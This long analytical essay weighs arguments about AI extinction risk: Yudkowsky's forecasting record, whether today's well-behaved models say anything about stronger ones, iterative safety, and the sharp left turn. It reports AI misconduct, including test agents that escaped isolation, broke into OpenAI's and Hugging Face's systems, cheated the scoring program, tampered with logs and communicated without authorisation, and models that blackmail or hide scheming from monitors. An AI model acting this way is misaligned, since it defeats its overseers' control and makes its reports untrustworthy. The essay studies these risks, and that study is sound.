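AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the best-known reply to Garfinkel. Ngo considers Yudkowsky one of the few best thinkers in the world on a very difficult topic. He argued that most people without a mixed record have no record at all, because they never made big claims, and that in new fields "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In terms of the calculation, original thinkers attempt questions that even the reliable ones usually get wrong, so their misses have a likelihood ratio close to one.

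Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky can be unusually innovative without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. He doesn't think, for example, that we can assume the first person to take the laboratory-leak theory of covid seriously is now the best judge of whether it is true. He also noted that people can be early because they are too confident. If so, some pioneers held beliefs more strongly than the evidence justified, and a reader should perhaps start with less trust in pioneers' probabilities.

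Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident. He would correct for this and then still give Yudkowsky's view of the world considerable weight. His illustration was a hypothetical organisation dedicated to solving Yudkowsky's health problems, whose value he took to depend mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research agenda are correct. Suppose Yudkowsky gives those claims 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. If a reader halves Yudkowsky's figure and gives the result 30% of the weight, the combined estimate is

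0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

This is about twice what the reader would believe without Yudkowsky. Ngo thinks a factor of two seldom changes a decision in a field this uncertain, and that the main reason to listen to him is to learn which ideas to take seriously.

Another commenter disagreed, because some decisions depend heavily on the exact probability. Preventing a deadly pandemic does little for humanity's long-term survival if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. A 50% chance of doom from AI therefore halves the long-term value of work on pandemics, a 95% chance divides it by 20, and a 99.99% chance divides it by 10,000. Yudkowsky's calibration matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to move money from pandemics to AI, and his record is relevant to judging it. His calibration matters less to a student who wants to know whether the subject deserves attention.

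### Trusting a person and assessing an argument

Garfinkel acknowledges that Yudkowsky doesn't ask people to defer to him and has written at great length so that they can judge his arguments for themselves. An argument's validity doesn't depend on who makes it. When someone finds a counterexample to a published theorem, mathematicians look for the faulty step in the proof, and the author's reputation doesn't affect whether they find one.

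The figures 0.8 and 0.1 describe a reader who relies almost entirely on the source. A reader who has worked through the argument might instead give the conclusion a probability of 0.50 if the author is reliable and 0.45 if not. If this reader's trust in the author falls from 0.5 to 0.25, their estimate drops only from 47.5% to about 46%. In general, the change in the estimate is the change in trust multiplied by the difference between those two probabilities, and checking the argument oneself makes that difference smaller.

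Few readers can check everything, though, so an author's reliability matters in at least three situations. Sometimes the author states a judgement without deriving it. Anyone can follow the reasoning that most goals make power useful, but the claim that training will almost *never* produce the intended goals depends on a feel for how training works, and a reader who has never trained a model has to take much of it on trust. A reader also sees only the considerations that the author thought of and chose to include. Finally, weighing many considerations takes skill. One of Garfinkel's commenters suspected that people read the arguments on both sides and then adopt Yudkowsky's weighing of them, partly because he is so confident and refers to complicated internal models that he often doesn't explain.

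The track-record argument is therefore strongest against the step from serious risk to near-certain extinction. A reader can conclude from the published premises that AI development might well go wrong, but putting the probability of extinction at 95% or more requires trusting someone's judgement about machines that nobody has built.

Some commenters wanted to count Soares's views as independent support for Yudkowsky's, since the two are very similar and Soares entered the field much later. Another replied that Soares probably wouldn't have become MIRI's executive director if he had disagreed with Yudkowsky. His agreement is some evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement from someone who had reached the same estimate without working closely with Yudkowsky.

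### The same standard for sceptics

If Yudkowsky deserves somewhat less trust for underrating neural networks, sceptics about AI risk should also be trusted somewhat less for underrating language models. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in a relevant field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The lower figure deserves to be taken seriously partly because superforecasters have excellent records, but in the 2022 tournament they did worse than experts on the questions about AI.

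On each of the four AI outcomes, the experts had assigned two to four times as much probability to what happened as the superforecasters had. Multiplying these ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but that overstates the evidence because the outcomes all resulted from the same rapid progress and so weren't independent. The evidence still counts against treating a superforecaster's opinion of AI as authoritative.

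It doesn't follow that the concerned experts are right about extinction. Across the 38 questions resolved so far, on subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. There are accurate forecasters on both sides, so it is hard to settle the question of AI risk by track record.

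A missed forecast weakens a sceptic's argument more when the conclusion depends on that forecast. Hofstadter, who had objected to Yudkowsky's diagram of intelligence in 2006, long believed that anything even remotely like a human mind was hundreds of years away. In 2023 he said that the accelerating progress had caught him completely off guard and left him with "a certain kind of terror". Anyone who dismissed AI risk because the technology was centuries away has lost that reason, even if their judgement is otherwise excellent. Pope and Barnett base their optimism on how neural networks learn, so the general failure to foresee language models does not weaken their case.

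Yudkowsky himself uses the track-record argument against moderates. He has cited a 2021 estimate that put the median date for general AI at 2050, saying that even others can now see it was "nuts", and he blames a wish to sound reasonable. That forecast has not strictly failed, since 2050 is still far off, though it does look late. One commenter objected that people who made no forecast at the time are too ready to agree afterwards that the answer was obvious. He argued that they should give credit for correct predictions made in advance and ignore later claims that everybody should have known. The same caution applies to critics who now find it obvious that neural networks were going to work.

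## The defence that the hard part of alignment comes later

The behaviour of existing AI systems is more direct evidence about alignment than anyone's forecasting record. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when Collier reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September 2025, and she observed that open hostility like Sydney's had become vanishingly rare. If training almost never produces the goals that developers intend, it is surprising that the resulting systems are mostly so helpful.

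Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the hard-part-later defence, the claim that good behaviour in today's systems says little about systems able to defeat human control. The defence has a weak form, in which today's good behaviour is limited evidence about those later systems, and a strong form, in which it is no evidence at all. Let F be the proposition that alignment will fail in an AI able to take over, and G the observation that today's AIs behave well. The likelihood ratio is

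P(G | F) / P(G | not F)

In the weak form of the defence, this ratio is somewhat below one, so G should make F a little less probable. In the strong form, it is exactly one, so G should not change the probability of F, however long chatbots behave well.

Yudkowsky and Soares tend to make the weaker claim. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, quote them writing that an AI's insistence on its friendliness is "just not very much evidence about its internal state", since its developers trained it until it said such things. Collier attributes the stronger claim to them, writing that they don't believe studying current systems can teach us anything. Harms rejects this reading in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He thinks Yudkowsky would call present alignment work insufficient but not irrelevant.

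### Why behaviour might change with power

Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book. They distinguish "before", when an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist correction, from "after", when it could succeed if it tried.

Suppose you are thinking of making your co-worker Bob the dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job. He also has no chance to order the army to intimidate parliament, so the trial can't show whether he would. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this difficulty the "King Lear problem", after the king who had to judge his daughters before he gave them power over him.

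The argument is that an AI too weak to win gains nothing by resisting its developers, so it will cooperate even if its goals are quite different from theirs, as long as it understands its position. An AI that shares their goals will cooperate too. Harms adds that a weak AI might not think about taking over, because doing so wouldn't help it get anything. Its developers could then read its thoughts perfectly and find nothing wrong. He thinks it is hard to judge whether the first dangerous AI will differ from earlier models in this way.

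A more powerful AI will also face situations that its training did not cover. The critical essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* restates this step as the claim that developers will train AI agents on tasks that are easy to grade, in settings where they can't cause a disaster, and that the agents will later become much more intelligent and have many more options. This could cause trouble even if no AI had ever deceived anyone, because a goal that led an AI to behave well with its old options may lead it to do something terrible with the new ones.

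Developers could try to use a simulation to fool an AI into believing it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this might work, given a good enough theory of how the AI thinks. Without one, nobody can tell whether the AI's state of mind in the simulation matches the one it would have if the chance were real. A theory that fits today's AI may also fail for its successors, whose internal workings will probably be different.

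The last step in the argument is that the decisive test can't be repeated, because if the first AI able to take over does so, its developers won't get to revise their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to the designers of space probes, who also can't test in the conditions that matter. Those designers sometimes succeed at the first attempt, but they have well-tested physics to rely on.

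These steps show that good behaviour may fail to carry over, but not how often it would. One commenter on Barak's essay pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, because few of the countless differences between the two places matter to the machine. To get from the weak form of the defence to the strong one, or to near-certain failure, a defender has to show that the ability to take over affects an AI's conduct more than being in Australia affects the machine. The argument about incentives gives some reason to think so, but only for an AI that already has the wrong goals.

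### Whether current models are the right kind of system

Some defenders of the strong form argue that the risk arguments don't apply to current language models. The arguments are about minds that model the world, search for plans and compare them by their expected results, as people do. If language models only respond to prompts with learned habits, the absence of scheming in them is no more reassuring than its absence in a calculator. These defenders therefore agree with optimists about language models but remain pessimistic about general AI.

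On this view, the limits that make language models safe also keep them from doing original science or running a company, and AI developers are working hard to remove those limits. A developer might correctly conclude that today's models can't scheme (pursue hidden aims while pretending to cooperate), then make a small improvement that removes the property this conclusion depended on. The developer would still think of the new system as just a language model with a tweak.

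Critics of this view ask what evidence would count if language models don't. One critic imagined a world where people fear an invasion by superintelligent aliens. Scientists capture an animal from the aliens' planet that is about as clever as a chimpanzee, and teach it to summarise novels and follow instructions harmlessly. The critic thought this would surely be some relief. A defender answered with the example of a tribe that adopts a stray puppy from a technologically advanced city. The tribe can't learn from the puppy's loyalty whether the city's rulers plan to seize the tribe's land.

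The critic conceded that a steerable puppy would be little evidence, but argued that language models remain steerable while doing intellectually impressive work. He put the evidence at 1.5 to 1 or 2 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis that AI can greatly accelerate science without dangerous planning of its own. If the same ratios applied to F, a 50% credence in failure would fall to 40% or 33%, which puts a number on the weak form of the defence. He thought people should make small revisions like this as each new system appears and larger ones as systems get closer to general AI.

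The strong form of this defence is most plausible for models that only answer questions. It becomes less plausible as developers turn these models into agents, which work on a task for hours or days, use software tools and adjust their plans. A defender who says these agents are still the wrong kind of system should be able to name the ability they lack. If the agents are the right kind, their conduct has begun to count as evidence.

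### One try or many

Barnett and colleagues, writing for the AI company Mechanize, reject a sharp line between AIs too weak to overpower humanity and AIs that could. Engineers made cars, planes and electricity safe by releasing successive versions and fixing what went wrong. AI developers can do the same, they argue, unless AI jumps instantly from helplessness to overwhelming power. Microsoft is somewhere between the two, because nobody could easily switch it off but it couldn't wipe out humanity. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to spend time in this middle range, where people can observe problems and correct them.

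Their other example is a programme of genetic engineering that makes each generation more intelligent. The descendants might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, yet it would be odd to say that humanity had only one try at making the programme safe. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a final threshold makes all earlier experience useless. But the programme would have two advantages that AI developers lack, because enhanced humans would start with human motives and each generation would take about twenty years to grow up.

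Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the hope that slow progress will make AI safer by comparing AI to enslaved dragons, which will roast their owners once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer. They point instead to OpenAI's models from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which became far more controllable because the company released them, noticed problems and patched them, without first discovering a general solution to alignment.

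In *Will there be warning shots?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same patching and draw the opposite conclusion. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that attempted a moon landing succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the misbehaviour is rare, without finding out what caused it. Chatbots were still flattering their users in August 2025, months after some widely reported cases ended in psychosis and suicide.

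The comparison explains why some kinds of iteration are more informative than others. A patch based on an understanding of the cause will probably work in new conditions, whereas one that only suppresses a symptom may not. Patches made without that understanding can still work in new conditions. Engineers have often made things reliable before they could explain them, although they could usually tolerate further failures.

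Barak argues for iteration by responding to the story of Bob. In reality, he writes, there will be many Bobs. They will start as interns, then become junior workers and managers of other Bobs, and perhaps one will be mayor of an actual town and another will run a province. For the bad ending to come without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still failing at some of his other tasks, which Barak finds very unlikely. He expects failures that grow in size, and thinks that if humanity loses, it will have "had many shots and missed them all".

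A commenter answered with a model of how gradual progress could still produce a sudden change. Suppose an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act once it thinks the chance has reached 23%. Its developers see nothing for 22 days. If they could trick the AI into overestimating its chances by five points, it would rebel on day 18, when its real chance was 18%. They would then probably catch it and could study it, although the commenter didn't know what they should do next.

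Barak objected that this scenario assumes an AI that cares only about takeover and acts as a single entity. If several companies each run many copies of their own models, people may catch some copies trying to escape, even if every copy calculates its chances correctly. AIs with hidden aims should also reveal them while pursuing gains smaller than takeover. Both points make early warnings more likely, but neither guarantees that a warning will come from a system resembling one that could take over.

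Another participant worries about a case in which every scheming AI above a certain level of ability can reliably hide its scheming, and takeover becomes possible only at some higher level. Researchers could then study only schemers below the first level, but their methods would have to work up to the second. Even just below the first level, they couldn't easily tell whether a method had removed the scheming or had taught the AI to conceal it slightly better. He called this scenario relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible.

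### Harms's asteroid and Collier's answer

Collier's review defends gradualism by arguing that if AI progress is continuous, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal". Harms replied with his killer asteroid analogy, in which experience from earlier missions helps the engineers but doesn't give them a second attempt. He also compares Collier's hope to a role-playing game in which the player practises on weak enemies before meeting the final boss. He thinks practice helps and would like humanity to have a lot of it, but he doesn't count beating weak enemies as an extra try at the boss, because it is a different and probably easier goal.

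Replying under his essay, Collier withdrew some of her language about intelligence explosions, but she still thinks the book's argument needs a radical break between the first dangerous AI and its predecessors. She says there is no single IQ at which a system becomes capable of world domination. The takeover in the book, for example, depends heavily on biological engineering, and the biologists she has asked doubt that anyone could do such work without many slow real-world experiments. She therefore expects a wide range of AI abilities in which the outcome still depends on how people respond.

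She also poses a dilemma about Sable, the fictional AI in the book. Sable's developers let it think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to escape their control. Defenders told her that Sable doesn't break with the past, because it has the same drives as earlier models that cheated on tests and is just better at acting on them. In that case, she asked, why wouldn't studying the earlier models help to contain Sable? If Sable is radically new, she argues, the book needs an argument that such a break is likely.

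One defender replied that safeguards have repeatedly failed in ways that surprised their designers, so we should expect them to fail again. Collier thought this more convincing than the argument she found in the book, but noted that plenty of safeguards have also worked. She thinks that whether a clever enough AI can get past a safeguard depends on the AI and the safeguard.

Harms is right that gradual progress doesn't make a fatal error survivable. But "one try" is misleading, because the danger continues after a success. As another commenter put it, humanity would be playing a repeated game that it can lose only once. Suppose ten generations of AI are able to take over, and each has a 5% chance of being misaligned enough to do so. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If developers learn enough from each success to halve the risk from the next generation, the chance is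 about 90%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how learning could matter a great deal even when a single failure is fatal.

Collier concludes only that gradual progress is a good reason to believe that we *might* be fine. This is a weaker claim than her sentence about "more than one shot" suggests, but it is enough to dispute near-certain doom. In the comments under *The Problem*, an essay that sets out MIRI's case, one reader estimated that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. The figure is a guess, but someone who accepted it would lower a 95% chance of takeover to about 32%.

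*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* takes a position between the two sides, arguing that every alignment plan, theoretical or experimental, lacks some critical feedback and has to assume that its solution will generalise. It recommends making each step much smaller. Defenders and critics could both accept this, although they would disagree about how small a step must be to be safe.

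### What good and bad behaviour are worth

Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour but treat several kinds of bad behaviour as evidence for their theory. One of their supplements, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, lists examples that include Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail in a test and its Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares say these cases look just like what their theory of "alien drives" predicts.

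Suppose the probability of seeing some kind of serious misbehaviour in today's models is 0.2 if alignment will later fail and 0.05 if it will hold. Someone whose credence in failure is 0.5 and who then sees the misbehaviour should raise it to

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.8

If they look for the misbehaviour and don't find it, the calculation uses the remaining probabilities, 0.8 and 0.95:

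0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

The credence must fall if no misbehaviour is seen, because the two possible credences, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the starting credence. Misbehaviour has a probability of 0.125, and 0.125 × 0.8 + 0.875 × 0.457 = 0.5. If seeing misbehaviour raised the credence but not seeing it left the credence at 0.5, a person could expect to become more pessimistic, whatever the truth was. Anyone who counts misbehaviour as a warning must therefore count its absence as some reassurance.

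The reassurance from good behaviour may be much smaller than the warning from misbehaviour. In this example, misbehaviour moves the credence by 30 percentage points and its absence moves it by about four. Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently give one case of blackmail more weight than a thousand polite answers, particularly as those answers come from the same few models and aren't independent tests, but consistency does require them to give the polite answers some weight.

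A defender may object that the AIs that matter most would hide. Hiding can be added to the calculation. Of the cases in which alignment will later fail, let a share c involve an AI that conceals its aims perfectly for now and so behaves exactly like an aligned one. After n independent tests without misbehaviour, the likelihood ratio is

c + (1 − c) × (0.8 / 0.95)ⁿ

However large n becomes, the ratio can't fall below c. With the same starting credence of 0.5, the results are:

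| Share of failures that stay hidden (c) | Credence in failure after misbehaviour in one test | After ten clean tests | After any number of clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | approaches 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.37 | never below 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.48 | never below 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | stays at 0.50 |

The last row is the strong form of the defence. Only someone who believes that *every* failure would stay hidden can hold it consistently, and that person can't treat blackmail in a test as a warning either, because it would be equally likely whether or not alignment was going to fail. Many defenders seem to believe something close to the 0.9 row, where good behaviour is very weak evidence and bad behaviour is much weaker evidence than they imply when they cite it.

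Barnett and colleagues think the suspicion that an AI is hiding its motives would also justify distrusting people. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be generous or could be plotting to poison everyone, but we eat the cookies unless we have specific evidence of a plot. Barnett and colleagues are right that the mere possibility of a hidden motive isn't evidence for one. But we trust the co-worker partly because we know that very few people poison their colleagues, and we have no comparable record for AIs that have had the chance to take over.

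One of Barak's co-authors on a study of scheming warned that the observed rate of misbehaviour will tend to fall to zero, and that this will look like progress, as models get better at recognising tests and companies train them not to misbehave in those tests. In the calculation, this means c rises over time. A clean record is therefore better evidence when the model can't recognise tests.

### The Hugging Face incident

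In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skill got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that OpenAI was running with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

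Outsiders also examined it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days of work at OpenAI's premises for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), about 1,200 agents were involved, and within four hours they found a way to cheat on all the tasks. They then spent days on coordinated attempts to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and also tried to tamper with logs.

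OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. Neither account describes an AI that was waiting to take over the world. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Many agents already had the answers they needed but kept going because they expected a further check on how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

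OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. The company reports that its models have cheated in more complex ways as they have become more capable. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, models became better at doing what ordinary users ask, but under pressure to succeed at very hard tasks, more capable models have found more serious ways to break the rules.

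The incident also tested iteration, with mixed results. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant this was. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the affected system, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarises the company's technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

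OpenAI reacted strongly once it understood what had happened. It locked away the model's weights, delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, tightened isolation and devoted more computing power to monitoring models' written reasoning. Barnett and colleagues would presumably see this as the process they describe, in which a failure that people survive leads to better safeguards. But the July repair had also looked adequate until the agents got round it three days later, and nobody yet knows whether the August measures address the cause or only the routes these agents used.

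The strong form of the defence gave no reason to expect the incident or to be surprised by it. It holds that the conduct of present systems is no evidence about later ones, so its defenders can't cite the break-in as vindication. But anyone who thought language models were safe because they couldn't pursue a plan has to revise that view, since these agents pursued one together for days.

The weak form fits what happened better. Someone who holds it would expect models to behave mostly well in familiar situations, but would be less sure how more capable models would act in unfamiliar ones. The incident should make that person somewhat more pessimistic. How much more depends on how likely such a break-in was even if alignment will hold, given that OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had removed some safeguards. If the probability of such an incident was 0.6 if alignment will later fail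 and 0.3 if it will hold, someone who thought failure had a probability of 0.5 should now raise that to 0.67. A summer without such an incident would have lowered it to 0.36.

The incident also bears on the defence's first step, that weak systems have nothing to gain by resisting and so will behave. These agents could not have defeated humanity, but they broke important rules for a test score. They hid little from anyone who could read their notes, and one wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" before the attack continued. Misaligned behaviour in present systems is thus often visible, so a clean record is more informative than it would be if they all concealed such behaviour well.

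Barak had predicted visible failures of growing size, and the attack was one, though he had also allowed that people might explain such failures away. One of METR's investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in 2025 that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so a system too weak to be dangerous may never give an unmistakable warning. The July agents gave a fairly clear warning, but future agents may be better at avoiding detection.

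## The sharp left turn

An AI with the wrong goals might behave well only because it is too weak to gain anything by rebelling. Soares has another reason for expecting today's good behaviour to end, and it doesn't require any AI to have been pretending. He thinks an AI's abilities will at some point start to work far outside its training, while whatever made it behave well will not. He calls this the sharp left turn. The short reference entry in the AI Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* (2024) describes an AI whose capabilities generalise across many domains while its earlier alignment properties fail to. It doesn't mention speed, although the name suggests a sudden change.

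### Why alignment would not follow

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares predicts that some team will eventually train an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less single-handedly. He doubts that its developers will need to train it for its most skilled feats. Humans, after all, landed on the moon even though natural selection never selected for rocket engineering.

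He explains this with an "attractor well", a low point towards which many kinds of training push a system. An AI learning to play a game, write a program or predict the weather does better if its beliefs are accurate and its plans work, so very different tasks teach the same general skills. But the well does not determine what the AI uses those skills for. An AI with the goal of obtaining diamonds needs accurate beliefs as much as one with the goal of making people happy, so the pressure towards accurate beliefs favours neither goal.

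Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs learn to pursue objectives the staff describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and to answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. OpenMind had trained it not to persuade itself that bad situations are unlikely, and it still follows that lesson because doing so makes its beliefs more accurate. The training to accept being shut down fails, because an AI that reasons well about its situation will see that it can achieve very little once it is off.

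None of this requires the AI to rewrite its own code, just as humans outstripped every other animal without being able to redesign their brains. Soares regards alignment as a normal scientific problem, not an extraordinarily difficult one, though it is made harder by the need to solve it before anyone has much experience with general AI. He is pessimistic mainly because almost nobody is working on the parts he considers hard.

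Even if nothing pulls the AI's goals towards ours, it doesn't follow that its alignment will fail. If training had given an AI decent goals, greater ability might simply make it better at pursuing them. Soares has to assume that training will instead produce a collection of shallow habits and patches, which the AI's real aims will override once it can think clearly about them. He bases that assumption mostly on a comparison with human evolution.

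### The separate claims

Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong divided the hypothesis into three main claims, with two optional additions that would make the danger greater. Only some of them require a sudden change:

| Claim | Does it need a sudden change? |
|---|---|
| Capabilities will generalise to many domains without training in each | No |
| *Optional:* they will do so in all domains at the same time | No, but they must rise together |
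| *Optional:* they will do so in a discrete jump | Yes |
| Alignment techniques that worked before will fail during the transition | No, but the new system must differ in kind from the old |
| People will be unable to prevent the failure or correct it | Only if the reason is that events move too fast to notice |

Krakovna and her colleagues describe two ways people might fail to intervene. They might not notice the transition, because it is too quick or they aren't paying attention. Or they might notice it but be unable to solve the problem in the time available. The second failure could happen over several years, so evidence that AI progress is gradual weakens the hypothesis without refuting it.

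They also suggest that a jump might occur when an AI that is improving steadily at many skills acquires one that the others depend on, such as an understanding of its own place in the world. Its existing abilities may then suddenly become much more useful. Something similar happens on a small scale when a few worked examples in a prompt bring out an ability that a language model already had.

The claim about alignment techniques is the most distinctive part of the hypothesis. In a later comment, one of the four described the sharp left turn as a special case of a more widely accepted account of AI risk. That account also holds that capabilities will generalise and people will fail to intervene, but its claim about alignment techniques is weaker, for example that existing tools will miss deceptive reasoning in more powerful systems. Someone can therefore reject the sharp left turn and still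 worry about catastrophe.

### What human evolution is evidence of

Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it gave them hunger and a desire for sex, not a wish to spread their genes. People who understand genetics still have these desires, and they use condoms. Soares thinks this illustrates both halves of his hypothesis, because human abilities generalised well enough to land people on the moon, while the "alignment" with genetic fitness did not generalise with them.

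Some people tell him that a large organisation such as a government would have a slightly weaker AI first, which would prevent any single system from taking control of the future. He replies that several of the animal kingdom's records, such as airspeed, altitude and weight of cargo carried, rose sharply when humans arrived. His critics answer that natural selection wasn't a very intelligent designer, or that culture caused the jump and AI will arrive in a world that already has culture.

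Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, developed the point about culture into a full objection. An animal learns all its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, which adds up to more than 1.2 billion over a twenty-year generation. Evolution takes one step in that time. Once humans could teach their children, a little of this learning began to accumulate. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

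On this account, human capabilities grew suddenly because evolution had been discarding almost all of the learning it produced. AI developers don't discard learning this way, because gradient descent adjusts the weights of the trained network itself, and the network keeps what it has learned. Pope argues that to reproduce what happened in evolution, a developer would have to build an inner learning process whose target had nothing to do with human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and then let it run without supervision. He compares this to a car maker using landmines as hubcaps, where other car makers could learn nothing about their own cars from the explosions.

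Pope also rejects the half of the analogy that concerns alignment. Each person's brain starts learning afresh from the rewards and experiences around it. A modern person who prefers ice cream to roots is the result of a new training run on different data, rather than a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then deployed in the modern one. We can therefore learn little from this preference about how one trained system will behave when its circumstances change.

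He does think AI progress could become very fast, either because AIs speed up AI research or because they gather their own training data. He expects alignment methods to keep working in the first case. As evidence, he lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities. He predicts no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairs, and recommends testing them. One reader objected that all eleven advances were fairly small, and that larger ones would change more of the system at once.

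In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) thinks Pope demands far too close a match. In his view, an inner learning process doesn't need a billionfold advantage to escape control, whether or not anybody created it deliberately. He also finds Pope's two routes to fast progress very similar to human culture. AIs that improve AI training resemble people who work out how to teach others, and AIs that seek out data resemble parents who choose what their children learn from. If AIs could do the work of human researchers, at high speed and in many copies, Mowshowitz would expect a vast superintelligence within years at most.

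Pope replied in the comments under *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that fast progress alone is not a sharp left turn, because alignment also has to fail. He is right about the definition, and much of what Mowshowitz wrote about speed does not settle whether alignment would fail.

Mowshowitz's better argument treats human history as evidence about AI. If human civilisation had taken millions of years to develop, with steady gains throughout, and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, anyone would find that reassuring. What actually happened must therefore count at least slightly in the other direction, just as someone alarmed by a chatbot's misbehaviour must take some comfort from its absence. Pope replied that the hypothetical world is close to impossible, given how evolution works, and that seeing it would contradict nearly all his models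 of how learning processes gain abilities.

Both can be right, because the strength of the evidence depends on how surprising the outcome was. If evolution's wasteful two-level process made the human take-off almost inevitable, we should have expected to see it whether or not AI will take a sharp left turn, so it is almost no evidence either way. Mowshowitz agreed that, if so, people should stop citing the history and discuss the mechanism. But Pope's mechanism may not fully explain human progress. A commenter pointed out that humans made a second leap when they took up farming, long after culture had begun to accumulate, and suspected that the cause was something general about intelligence.

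### Does alignment generalise farther than capabilities?

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach detailed lessons. But in his review of the debate, *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), he argues that Pope has explained only one of three ingredients of human progress, the passing on of ideas. People also select the ideas that make sense, and then build on those without limit. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had given them any new data.

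Language models are very good at absorbing ideas, but when Byrnes wrote his review, he thought no publicly available model could select and accumulate them to any significant degree. A model might notice a mistake mid-conversation, but this didn't permanently change what it knew. For Byrnes, the sharp left turn is the transition to AI that can absorb, select and accumulate ideas by itself in any field. He thought this hadn't happened yet, so the good behaviour of existing models couldn't show how it would go. He expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years.

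A commenter was reassured by the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for text prediction rises as the 20th power of the desired accuracy. On that rule, doubling the accuracy takes about a million times as much computing power, so successive models should improve gradually and developers can learn from each. Byrnes answered that humans went from making stone tools 100,000 years ago to making nuclear weapons now with roughly the same brains, without anyone giving them more neurons or better training. He worries about that kind of improvement, which the computing power needed for scaling doesn't obviously limit.

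Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story about a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them pain so that they avoid injury and a sweet tooth so that they eat ripe fruit, then tests the design in Africa, where it works. When she returns today, she finds contraceptives, video games and ice cream. Humans still have the drives she gave them, but they have created options she never considered. AI developers who design the training and then let an AI invent new technology could be surprised in the same way. Byrnes acknowledges that Ev might still be fairly pleased, since humans haven't died out and most still want children.

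Byrnes attributes the opposite thesis, that alignment generalises *farther* than capabilities, to Beren Millidge and Pope. People usually find it much easier to know what they want than to achieve it. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. So if an AI acquires human preferences at all, it acquires preferences about things that neither it nor anybody else can yet do, and it can ask people when it is unsure.

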